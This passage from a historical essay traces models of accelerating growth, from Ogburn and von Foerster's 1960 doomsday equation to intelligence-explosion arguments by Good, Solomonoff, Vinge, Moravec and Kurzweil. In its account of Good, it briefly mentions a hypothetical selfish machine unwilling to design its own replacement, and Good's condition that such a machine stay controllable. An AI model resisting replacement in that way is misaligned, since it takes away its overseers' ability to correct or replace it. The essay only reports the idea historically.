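
With Dorothy Thomas, he supported this account with a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented the telephone in 1876, and six men claimed to have invented the electric railway. Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas's question, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*,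 the sociologist Robert Merton argued more fully that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are working on the problem.

Critics later attacked the list for being vague about what counts as the same discovery, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. Some entries are loose. One method of calculating logarithms has five inventors spread over 182 years, and the list includes Mendel's work on heredity, which others repeated 35 years later. Even a perfect list would show only that existing knowledge makes particular inventions likely, not how fast inventions accumulate. The list also suggests a weakness in the loop, because extra inventors add less if they often duplicate each other's work.

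Ogburn's best statistics were counts of American patents since 1840. These counts could not isolate the effect of the stock, because a growing country with more inventors would produce more patents anyway. He made no dated forecast and warned against extending a fitted formula beyond the data. He still expected much faster change, and wondered whether people would eventually need 40 or 50 years of education to absorb what their ancestors had learned.

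### Meyer's shrinking intervals

In 1947 the French philosopher François Meyer proposed a law of evolutionary acceleration that covered both nature and human history. Roodman reports that Meyer's data for human history were four dates when he thought development had surged: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750.

The intervals between the surges are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly 40% as long as the one before. If that ratio continued, the next surge would come around 2010, and infinitely many more would follow before about 2180. This would be a finite-time singularity, which Adams's square roots don't produce because they shrink too slowly.

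But a historian who chose different turning points would get a different ratio, and three intervals are too few to test any ratio. Recent events are also better documented, so turning points near the present are easier to find. Meyer explained the acceleration with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a rule about measuring particles, when Ogburn's growing stock of inventions would have been a better explanation. Roodman calls Meyer's explanation pseudoscientific.

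### Hart's string of S-curves

The American sociologist Hornell Hart tried to explain how progress could accelerate even though individual technologies stop improving. In *Logistic Social Trends* (1945) and *Technological Acceleration and the Atomic Bomb* (1946), he studied how innovations spread and how human powers, such as destructive power, had increased. Each technology's surge follows a logistic curve, and then a new technology with a higher limit takes over. Hart thought that these surges had tended to become faster and larger, so the long-run trend accelerated. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later made a similar argument about computing.

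The logistic was popular at the time, and Spengler (1949), in *Theories of Socioeconomic Growth*, put it first in his survey of theories of social growth. But a string of logistics can produce almost any long-run curve, depending on how far apart the surges come. Suppose each new technology has a limit ten times as high as the last, and the first reaches its limit in year 50:

| Limit reached | Equal intervals | Each interval half the last | Each interval twice the last |
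|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | year 50 | year 50 | year 50 |
| 100 | year 100 | year 75 | year 150 |
| 1,000 | year 150 | year 87.5 | year 350 |
| 10,000 | year 200 | year 93.75 | year 750 |

With equal intervals, the long-run trend is exponential. With halving intervals, it reaches infinity by year 100, and with doubling intervals, growth keeps slowing. Every individual technology levels off in all three cases, so we can't tell whether progress as a whole will slow just because one technology is near its limit, and past surges don't guarantee another.

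A surge can end abruptly, as it did with the power of bombs. The Soviet Union's largest hydrogen bomb, tested in 1961, was over 3,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima 16 years earlier. No country has tested a bigger one since. The limit was partly military rather than physical, because armies had little use for a bigger bomb. Crewed travel also stopped getting much faster after Apollo 10 reached nearly 25,000 miles an hour in 1969.

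### Price counts science

Derek de Solla Price, a British physicist who became a historian of science, had much better data. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961) and *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he counted journals, abstracts, scientists and discoveries. About ten scientific journals had been founded by 1750, 100 by 1800, 1,000 by 1850 and 10,000 by 1900, including those that had since closed. A tenfold rise every 50 years means doubling every 15 years.

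The number of scientific abstracts and the membership of scientific institutes also doubled about every 15 years. The number of important discoveries doubled about every 20, so published work was growing faster than the number of major results. Price proposed a mechanism like Ogburn's, in which each advance leads to further advances at a fairly constant rate, so the number of new advances is proportional to the number already made.

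Price calculated that about seven-eighths of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. A 45-year career covers three doublings, so only one scientist in eight belongs to an earlier period. As Price pointed out, this would have been equally true in 1700, because steady exponential growth makes the present look exceptional at any date.

Price argued that this growth had to end because science was growing much faster than the population, which doubled only about every 50 years. Another hundredfold increase, which would take a century at the old rate, would give the world more scientists than people. He therefore thought that the exponential growth was the early part of a logistic curve, and that science was already leaving that part.

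Price thought that a quantity near its ceiling might swing up and down instead of simply flattening, or that researchers might start measuring something else. It might also begin a new logistic curve, which he called "escalation". The energy of particle accelerators had repeatedly escalated in this way, as each design approached its maximum and a new design went beyond it.

The number of new American physics doctorates peaked around 1970 and then fell, much as Price's argument implied, but world science has kept growing. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), in *Growth rates of modern science*, estimated that publications had grown by 4.1% a year over the long run, doubling about every 17 years. A model with four or five periods of different growth rates fitted their data best, so Price's steady exponential partly averaged over faster and slower periods. His ceiling on the share of people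 who can be scientists still holds for human scientists, but he predicted the slowdown too early for the world as a whole.

### Deevey's three waves

In 1960 the American ecologist Edward Deevey plotted a million years of human population in *Scientific American*. He estimated the early figures from assumed population densities. His totals rose from 125,000 people a million years ago to 5.3 million by 10,000 years ago, 86.5 million by 6,000 years ago, 133 million at the time of the Roman Empire and about 2.4 billion in 1950.

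Deevey saw three waves of population growth, which he attributed to toolmaking, farming and the scientific and industrial revolution. Each of these advances had raised the number of people the Earth could support. The second wave is clear in his figures, in which population grew 16-fold in the first 4,000 years of farming but only by about half in the next 4,000.

He used logarithmic scales on both axes, with time measured in years before the present. Each tenfold increase in population takes up the same height, and the step from a million years ago to 100,000 is as wide as the step from 1,000 years ago to 100. On such a plot, a straight rising line means hyperbolic growth. Deevey's waves roughly follow such a line, and Roodman notes that it implies an infinite population around the present. Between a million years ago and 1650, Deevey's population estimate rose about 4,400-fold while the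 number of years before 1960 fell about 3,200-fold, which is close to inverse proportion.

The scale also distorts the third and most recent wave. It gives more width to the 50 years from 1900 to 1950 than to the 8,000 years after farming began. Growth at any constant rate looks flatter nearer the right-hand edge, so this wave can seem to level off even though population was growing faster than ever.

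Extending the line therefore suggests an explosion, while extending the waves suggests a plateau, perhaps followed by a fourth wave. Deevey's own population figure for 2000, about 6.3 billion, was close to the actual number. But in the same autumn that he published his plot, the "doomsday equation" extended the hyperbola to infinity in 2026.

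## The 1960 doomsday equation and what became of it

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous 2,000 years. Their five-page paper came out in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist from Vienna who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois and was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

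Deevey's plot had implied much the same infinity, but without a fitted equation. Von Foerster and his students fitted one and gave a reason why a larger population should grow faster.

### People in a game against nature

They began with births and deaths. If each person adds $a$ people a year on average, counting births minus deaths, a population of $N$ grows according to

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN$$

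They called $a$ the productivity of the individual. If $a$ is constant, growth is exponential. Ecologists usually assume that $a$ falls as $N$ rises, because crowded animals compete for food. The simplest version of this assumption gives the logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes fairly well.

Von Foerster thought people were different because they communicate. Animals that can't communicate compete with each other, but people can form coalitions. If the coalitions become strong enough, the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. Adding people then makes the coalition more effective, so it can reduce dangers and improve living conditions. On this view productivity rises with numbers:

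$$a = a_0 N^{1/k}$$

Here $a_0$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the data. This is the rule given at the start of the history, with $B = 1/k$.

To solve it, consider the quantity $N^{-1/k}$, which shrinks as the population grows. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that it shrinks by the same amount, $a_0/k$, every year. Anything that shrinks by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when $N^{-1/k}$ is zero, $N$ is infinite. Calling that date $t_0$ gives

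$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

where $K = (k/a_0)^k$. The paper named $t_0$ "doomsday".

The growth rate at any time is $k$ divided by the number of years left. If $k$ is close to 1, population doubles in about half the remaining time, as in the earlier worked example. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but that is a slip, since its own formula gives 0.50.)

### The fit

Von Foerster and his students collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, many of them from encyclopedias and almanacs. They dropped estimates that seemed to have been copied from one another and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. The best-fitting values were:

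- $t_0$ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years
- $K$ = 1.79 × 10¹¹, give or take 0.14 × 10¹¹
- $k$ = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. The paper had tentatively assumed that productivity depended only weakly on population size, but the fitted $k$ implies a strong dependence. Productivity is almost exactly proportional to population, so a population twice as large grows at about twice the percentage rate.

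The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. The fraction 0.87 puts the date in mid-November, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032.

Even that margin is too narrow, because it assumes the equation has the right form and because different combinations of $t_0$ and $k$ can produce similar curves. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the equation, suggests a doomsday around 2100 with $k$ = 1.17, which also fits reasonably well.

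Von Foerster and his students went further in claiming the equation was reliable. They wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years using the evidence available in his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They did not show the calculations. Scholars did not begin to estimate world population until the 17th century, so for Charlemagne and Elizabeth the claim depends on figures reconstructed long after their deaths.

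Newer population reconstructions do not support applying von Foerster's hyperbola to all of history. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) found that a similar curve fitted to the data up to 1700 goes to infinity in the year 3130, so mathematicians in Elizabeth I's time would have missed von Foerster's date by about 1,100 years. He also found that population growth became about four times as steep around 1700, which he attributes to industry and fossil fuels. In his data, von Foerster's hyperbola describes only the three centuries from 1700 to 2000.

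The formula gives about 95 million people in AD 1, less than half the roughly 200 million in more recent estimates. For a million years ago it gives about 200,000, not far from Deevey's 125,000. Von Foerster and his students also calculated when the population would have been one person and got 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They presented this as a bit of fun, and pointed out that the equation assumes people can communicate.

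None of this tests the coalition argument, because the paper has no measure of how well people communicated or cooperated in any century. Its data show only that the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size, which we would also expect from Ogburn's explanation that more people include more inventors.

### The letters in *Science*

The journal printed two rounds of letters with replies. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) appeared in the first, on 24 March. In June the demographer Ansley Coale wrote a two-page letter, and von Foerster, Mora and Amiot replied at more than twice the length.

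The two sides disagreed about method as much as about the future. Demographers forecast population by estimating birth and death rates for each age group and asking how those rates might change. An equation for total population includes none of this. The natural scientists who defended the equation replied that the demographers were ignoring people's ability to communicate and so to enlarge the resources they live on.

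Von Foerster and his students returned to the argument in 1962 with a letter called *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. A projection works out what follows from certain assumptions, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Their 1960 paper contained both. Its subtitle gives a projection, that the population would become infinite if growth carried on as it had for 2,000 years. But in the text they also made a forecast, writing that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

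For a long time world population grew at least as fast as von Foerster's formula predicted. The formula gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion, and 4.7 billion for 1987, when there were about 5 billion. In *Papers on World Population*, the cybernetician Umpleby lists two later contributions to *Science*, James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and his own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). In 1990 Umpleby compared the dispute to a scientific revolution in which the coalition theory was replacing the demographers' approach. Population fell behind the formula in about 1994.

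### From one equation to several

While population was still ahead of the curve, other researchers extended the analysis to technology. François Meyer, whose four dated surges had implied a singularity in 1947, returned to the subject with the computer scientist Jacques Vallée. In *The Dynamics of Long-Term Growth* (1975), they argued that both technology and population had grown faster than exponentially over the long run. If a coalition keeps getting better at its game against nature, as the argument holds, its tools should show that improvement. But technology is harder to measure than population. The speed of vehicles and the power of engines can give quite different curves, and a researcher has to decide which one represents technology as a whole.

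The political scientist Rein Taagepera, who had trained as a physicist, separated the causes in *People, Skills, and Resources* (1979). Von Foerster's equation has population acting directly on its own growth rate. In an interaction model of Taagepera's kind, a larger population improves technological skills, and better skills make population grow faster. With $A$ for the level of skill, and $c$ and $h$ as constants, the simplest version is

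$$\text{growth rate of } N = cA \qquad\qquad \text{growth rate of } A = hN$$

The two equations produce hyperbolic growth only in combination. If either skill or population stayed fixed, the other would grow exponentially. The yearly increase in $N$ is $cAN$ and the yearly increase in $A$ is $hAN$, so the two rise in a fixed ratio. Once both are large compared with their starting values, $cA$ is close to $hN$. The growth rate of population, $cA$, is then roughly $hN$, which is von Foerster's equation with $k = 1$.

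When the loop is split in two, either half can fail on its own. If better technology stops leading to larger families, population growth can slow while technology keeps improving. This is close to what happened, and the single equation cannot represent it. Michael Kremer's 1993 economic version also has two links. Taagepera's third variable, resources, can also slow growth, because people can use resources up.

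### How population left the curve

The formula's predictions are easy to check against United Nations figures for world population:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth over the decade | Actual growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 17% | 22% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 21% | 20% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 27% | 20% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 37% | 16% |
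| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 58% | 14% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 143% | 12% |

The formula matched total population fairly well until the early 1990s, and its figure for 1990 was only about 5% too low. But it was already failing to match growth in the 1980s, when population grew by 20% and the formula required 27%. This failure didn't show in the total because population had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s, and the resulting excess took two decades to disappear.

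This explains why writers give such different dates for the break. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, date the change in the growth pattern to around 1970. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) shows the divergence becoming evident from the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Newsweek that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993, and Yakovenko's hyperbola holds until 2000. The growth rate is a better guide than the total to whether a singularity is approaching, since it began to fall about 20 years before the total crossed the curve.

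As another simple test, Yakovenko recommends plotting one divided by the population. If growth is hyperbolic with $k = 1$, this number falls in a straight line and reaches zero on doomsday. With population in billions, it fell from 0.33 in 1960 to 0.19 in 1990, a pace that would have brought it to zero around 2029. At that pace it would have been below 0.05 by 2020, but it was 0.13, and the line was flattening out.

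The curve had to fail eventually for biological reasons. Even in countries with very large families, annual births have rarely been much above 50 per 1,000 people. With no deaths, that would make population grow by about 5% a year, and the formula requires faster growth than this from 2007 onwards. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025 the formula has population doubling every six months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. Ord's argument about generation times applies literally here.

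People would have run out of room much later. At the start of 2026 the formula gives about 205 billion people, or 3,900 per square mile of land, which is somewhat more crowded than Bangladesh today. The density reaches one person per square foot about an hour before the singularity.

Population growth slowed decades before it came near the biological limit because women had fewer children, not because of hunger. The global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. Cohen criticises von Foerster because he "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Zaccone and Trachenko suggest that rising education may have caused the decline. Economists and demographers have other explanations for this demographic transition, which became a central problem for later models of population and ideas.

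Von Foerster was therefore right on the question that divided people in 1960. Pessimists expected population to outrun the food supply, but he wrote that technology would keep up for at least three more generations, as it had for the previous hundred. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, agrees that human ingenuity has kept the world mostly fed. The equation's mistake was to treat living standards and population growth as nearly the same thing, so that people who live better must also multiply faster. That described most of history fairly well, because better conditions meant fewer deaths, but the death rate can't fall below zero and the birth rate did not have to stay high.

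### New dates for the singularity

Physicists kept finding the hyperbola after demographers had dropped it. *Hominid evolution* (2010) presents it as an independent discovery, made earlier by von Foerster and again by von Hoerner in the 1970s, and moves the doomsday date to about 2040. Johansen and Sornette estimated 2052, give or take 10 years, and Yakovenko's refit gives 2030.

This spread comes partly from the choice of equation and partly from the data. As growth slows, a hyperbola fitted to the latest figures tends to reach infinity at a later date. Because the predicted date keeps moving back, a wrong forecast can go a long time without being disproved, so it helps to compare any singularity estimate with the dates that earlier versions of the same fit predicted.

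Recent authors avoid the infinity by changing the equation. Yakovenko adds a term that turns the singularity into a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The UN already puts world population at about 8.3 billion, though the World Bank series he used is slightly lower. Zaccone and Trachenko use a growth rate that can rise or fall exponentially with population, depending on the sign of one constant, which was positive until around 1970 and has been negative since. They warn that a return to the earlier pattern could bring a new doomsday as early as 2053.

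Both equations fit the slowdown, but only after the fact. A constant that changes sign in 1970 shows that growth changed but not why, so it is a poor guide to whether the sign will change back. Such models would need to connect the constant to something measurable, such as schooling or the cost of children, before their warning carried much weight.

### Joke, warning or lesson

Readers have never agreed on how seriously von Foerster meant the paper. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, which covered it in 1960, concluded that he did not believe in the infinity and was using it to get attention. The paper does contain jokes. It mentions space travel as a way to relieve overcrowding, with regret that the travellers couldn't be allowed back. Its most famous sentences say that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death."

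MacEachern (2026) searched von Foerster's papers at the University of Illinois for evidence of what he intended, and published *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* three days before the predicted doomsday. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and the drafts show some stagecraft. They originally had people "choke" to death, but he and his students changed this to the funnier "squeezed". He never admitted in public that any of it was a joke, and the ambiguity confused even him. When *Science* sent him a letter it was going to print, he took it for an attack and wrote a withering reply, which he had to rewrite in a hurry after the editors told him the letter was a joke.

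A housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote to von Foerster after reading about the paper in *Time*. She was middle-aged, had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again without wanting to be. She said that doctors offered only unreliable birth control, and that the population problem would soon be under control if women could choose how many children to have. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said and promised to use what influence he had.

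Von Foerster's private letter is better evidence of his views than his public replies, because he had no audience to impress. It suggests that he cared about the problem and preferred choice to coercion, which the paper leaves unclear. It can't show what he was thinking when he wrote the paper, and MacEachern does not say that it settles the question. MacEachern adds that von Foerster never wrote about human demography again, but he produced a report in 1966 called *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future*, so he was still interested in the subject after the joke.

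The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism based on cybernetics that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Von Foerster and his students thought the chosen population level mattered less than the ability to maintain it. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, the mechanism would have to limit births, cutting the average family to just over two children. They listed heavy taxes on larger families among the methods others had suggested, but did not choose one.

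### 13 November 2026

About 8.3 billion people were alive when the day came. Improbable Research's *Doomsday* (2026) had recommended November as a good time to appreciate the paper. The newspapers and magazines that marked the date mostly contrasted the fear of overcrowding in the paper with present worries about low birth rates.

*Science* itself published a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha, who had von Foerster's help early in his career, welcomed it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He wrote that Birchenall properly credited the model and its decades of successful predictions but missed the humour. Rocha had asked von Foerster about the 1960 paper and came away thinking that it was a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a fixed model is hopeless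 for a system that adapts, and a plea to act on population before the planet's limits curbed it.

Rocha's testimony is first-hand, though he is recalling a conversation long after 1960 with a man he admired. The second half of his reading fits the text well, but the first half is harder to find there. The paper praises the fit, says that the principle behind it will hold for at least three more generations, and never suggests that the model might fail by itself. It also says that a peoplo-stat would be "extraordinarily difficult" to establish. A reader who takes the whole paper as a parody of extrapolation has to assume that these passages are insincere. It is simpler to suppose that von Foerster believed in the mechanism and the danger, and made up the party date to get people to read about them.

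Families have since shrunk to roughly the size he asked for. In most countries couples did this without a control mechanism, although China used coercion for decades. A control mechanism would have stopped the decline at just over two children, but nothing has stopped it. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, published 17 days after the equation's doomsday date, finds that fertility is still falling, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick attribute this to modern life, which has made it easy to have no children and harder to have a third.

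## Machines that improve machines: futurists from Good to Kurzweil (1958 to 2005)

The feedback loop in the doomsday equation depended on a growing population, and it weakened when families got smaller. In the same years, a few mathematicians began to consider a loop in which machines would do the inventing, so it would not need more people.

### A conversation with von Neumann

The word "singularity" entered this history through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design early electronic computers and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how the "ever accelerating progress of technology" seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human life could not continue as we know it.

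The wording is Ulam's, though writers often quote it as von Neumann's. The sentence gives no date or mechanism, and no role to thinking machines. In mathematics, a function behaves wildly near an essential singularity, whereas a hyperbola simply goes to infinity at its singularity. If Ulam chose the term carefully, he meant that the future would become unpredictable.

Ulam wrote that von Neumann knew history in great detail and forecast events by extrapolating from it. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but he also expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards. The economy in his 1937 mathematical model grows at a constant rate, so the idea of acceleration did not come from that model.

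### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking, proposed a mechanism for the feedback loop in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, good enough to design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow and that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", so the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having many. He wanted researchers to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers first, to give people more time to adapt.

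Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested starting with a machine as intelligent as a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with the baby Newton's would cost only slightly more than that. People could then teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. In a note, Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than ever before in any science, a much weaker claim than a finite-time singularity. He also recognised that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, that very large brains might be impossible to organise, and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not.

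The best-known version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

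The third step has a small gap, because the definition compares the machine with any one person, while a large team would probably have built it. The fourth step has a much larger gap, because Good did not give a figure for how much better each machine would be than the last, or for how long each design would take. His premises are therefore compatible with three different outcomes. Suppose the second machine is 50% better than the first, the third is 25% better than the second, the fourth is 12.5% better than the third, and so on. Every machine then designs a better one, but none reaches 2.4 times the ability of the first. If every machine is instead 50% better than the last and takes a year to design, growth is exponential. For a singularity, the design times must also shrink.

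Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit this condition, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* prints it in full.

Good's dates were too early. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In a later passage, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the 20th century. He reasoned from the number of neurons in the brain and the speed of electronic parts, and had no growth curve to extend.

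### Solomonoff's equations

Suppose a fixed group of researchers doubles the speed of computers every two years, and then programs running on those computers take over the same research. The first doubling still takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third six months. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... adds up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite, even though the programs never become cleverer. By this arithmetic the 20th doubling takes about two minutes, which is far too little time to make a new chip.

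Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, published equations for a similar process. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that machines as capable as human computer scientists already existed and that people kept buying more of them. With the constant renamed, his model is

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \text{growth rate of } x = mc$$

Here $c$ is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and $x$ is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. $R$ is the yearly budget for machines. When $R = 1$, a year's budget at the starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community.

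The second equation describes research. A community of constant size doubles computing power per dollar every four years, which makes $m$ about 0.173. If machines double the size of the community, the doubling time falls to two years. The first equation describes the purchases. As computing gets cheaper, the same budget adds more machine researchers each year. Together they give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{m(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

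Once $c$ is large, its growth rate is roughly $mc/2$, which is proportional to its size. This gives the same hyperbola as the doomsday equation, with $B = 1$.

Solomonoff calculated that $c$ would become infinite after 4.62 years if $R$ is 1, after 11.11 years if it is 0.1 and after 21.51 years if it is 0.01. (These figures are slightly too high, since his equation gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Cutting the budget by 99% delays the singularity by only about 17 years, because the human researchers keep making computers cheaper.

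The model resembles Taagepera's, with machines in place of people. Population growth has a biological limit, but buyers can add machines as fast as factories make them. Solomonoff also pointed out that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but the next would cost very little, because its owners could copy the first one's memory. Economists would call the machine's skill nonrival, unlike the skill of a trained employee, which a company cannot copy.

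Solomonoff attached dates to the model. He estimated that in 1985 hardware with the power of a human brain cost perhaps $10 million, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025, and with another $10 million spent each year, the model would reach infinity around 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he still expected at least a 100-fold increase in those 11 years. The dates also depended on a general theory of problem-solving, which he thought might take from one to 50 years to develop.

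Solomonoff's weakest assumption is that a community of constant size can keep halving the cost of computing every four years. Past improvements had needed new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that his confidence in undiscovered ones was a "faith based on performance of the past". Each halving doubles the number of machines that a steady budget buys, so his equations still produce a singularity even if each halving needs more research than the last, unless the research needed at least doubles each time.

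### Vinge's word and Moravec's mathematics

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the singularity, a word he had used in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. The essay has no equations. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg calls Vinge's central argument a restatement of Good's.

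Vinge later distinguished two speeds of takeoff in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005). A "soft takeoff" lasts years, and people may disagree about when it begins and ends, while a "hard takeoff" is very short.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tried to supply the missing mathematics in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He wrote $W$ for the world's knowledge and $V$ for the speed of computers, and assumed that each extra unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so $V = e^W$. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, which is a version of Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

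Moravec then let computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, alongside the people:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = 1 + V \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1}{e^{-t} - 1}$$

Time $t$ is negative before the singularity, which occurs at $t = 0$. The table applies this to a world in which people working alone would double computer speed every two years. A speed of 1 means that computers contribute as much to research as people do.

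| Years before the singularity | Speed with computers helping | Speed with people alone | Computers' share of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 28 | 0.97 | 97% |

Ten years before the singularity, computer speed in Moravec's model differs by only about 3% from what steady exponential growth would produce. A long record of steady exponential growth in computing is therefore not evidence for or against the model. The share of research done by computers is more informative, because in the model the singularity comes exactly one doubling time, at the earlier steady rate, after that share reaches half.

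Moravec thought that $V = e^W$ was "surely too optimistic". The formula holds if innovations are independent, so that a better sorting method and a better circuit multiply each other's effects. But much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computing. He found that many weaker assumptions, including $V = W^2$, still produced a singularity, while $V = W$ produced only exponential growth.

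Moravec's second note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), explored the boundary between those cases. Any power of $x$ above 1 in the yearly increase gave a singularity, while an increase of $x(1 + \log x)$ gave only a double exponential. Squaring the logarithm gave a singularity again. So a very small change in an assumption that nobody could measure can determine whether the curve ever reaches infinity.

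### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil explains in Edge's *The Singularity* that most inventions fail because the market is not ready for them, and that he therefore began tracking technology trends to time his own.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century. Exponential growth would be a straight line on the graph's logarithmic scale, but the curve bent upwards. The doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and about one year by 2001.

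His law combines two feedback loops. People use the methods from one stage of progress to create the next, and as a technology becomes more effective, they put more resources into improving it. Sandberg sets out Kurzweil's mathematics. In simplified form, with $W$ for knowledge and $N$ for the computing resources devoted to increasing it, the model is

$$\text{growth rate of } W = kN \qquad\qquad N = N_0e^{gt}$$

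With $N$ constant, the first loop alone gives exponential growth. When $N$ grows exponentially, the growth rate of knowledge does too, and $W$ follows a double exponential.

Kurzweil's second equation does not match the second loop he describes. He says that success attracts resources, so $N$ should depend on $W$, but in his equation $N$ grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to knowledge. Because $N$ does not depend on $W$, his model produces a double exponential. Sandberg points out that if $N$ responded positively to $W$, the model would have a finite-time singularity.

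In an exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil gave another reason to prefer the double exponential. He argued that doubling the number of internet users does not double the internet's value to each of them. If the value to one user rises with the logarithm of the number of users $n$, the total value is proportional to $n \log n$, close to Moravec's borderline case. Logarithmic growth in value per user is plausible for a network, but he gave little reason to think knowledge behaves the same way. He also tentatively ruled out faster growth because infinite information seemed unlikely, though that does not exclude hyperbolic growth up to some limit.

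Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean a period when growth would be so fast that it seemed infinite to people who had not enhanced their own intelligence. The rates would remain finite, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years, which is the same order of magnitude.

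### S-curves and milestones

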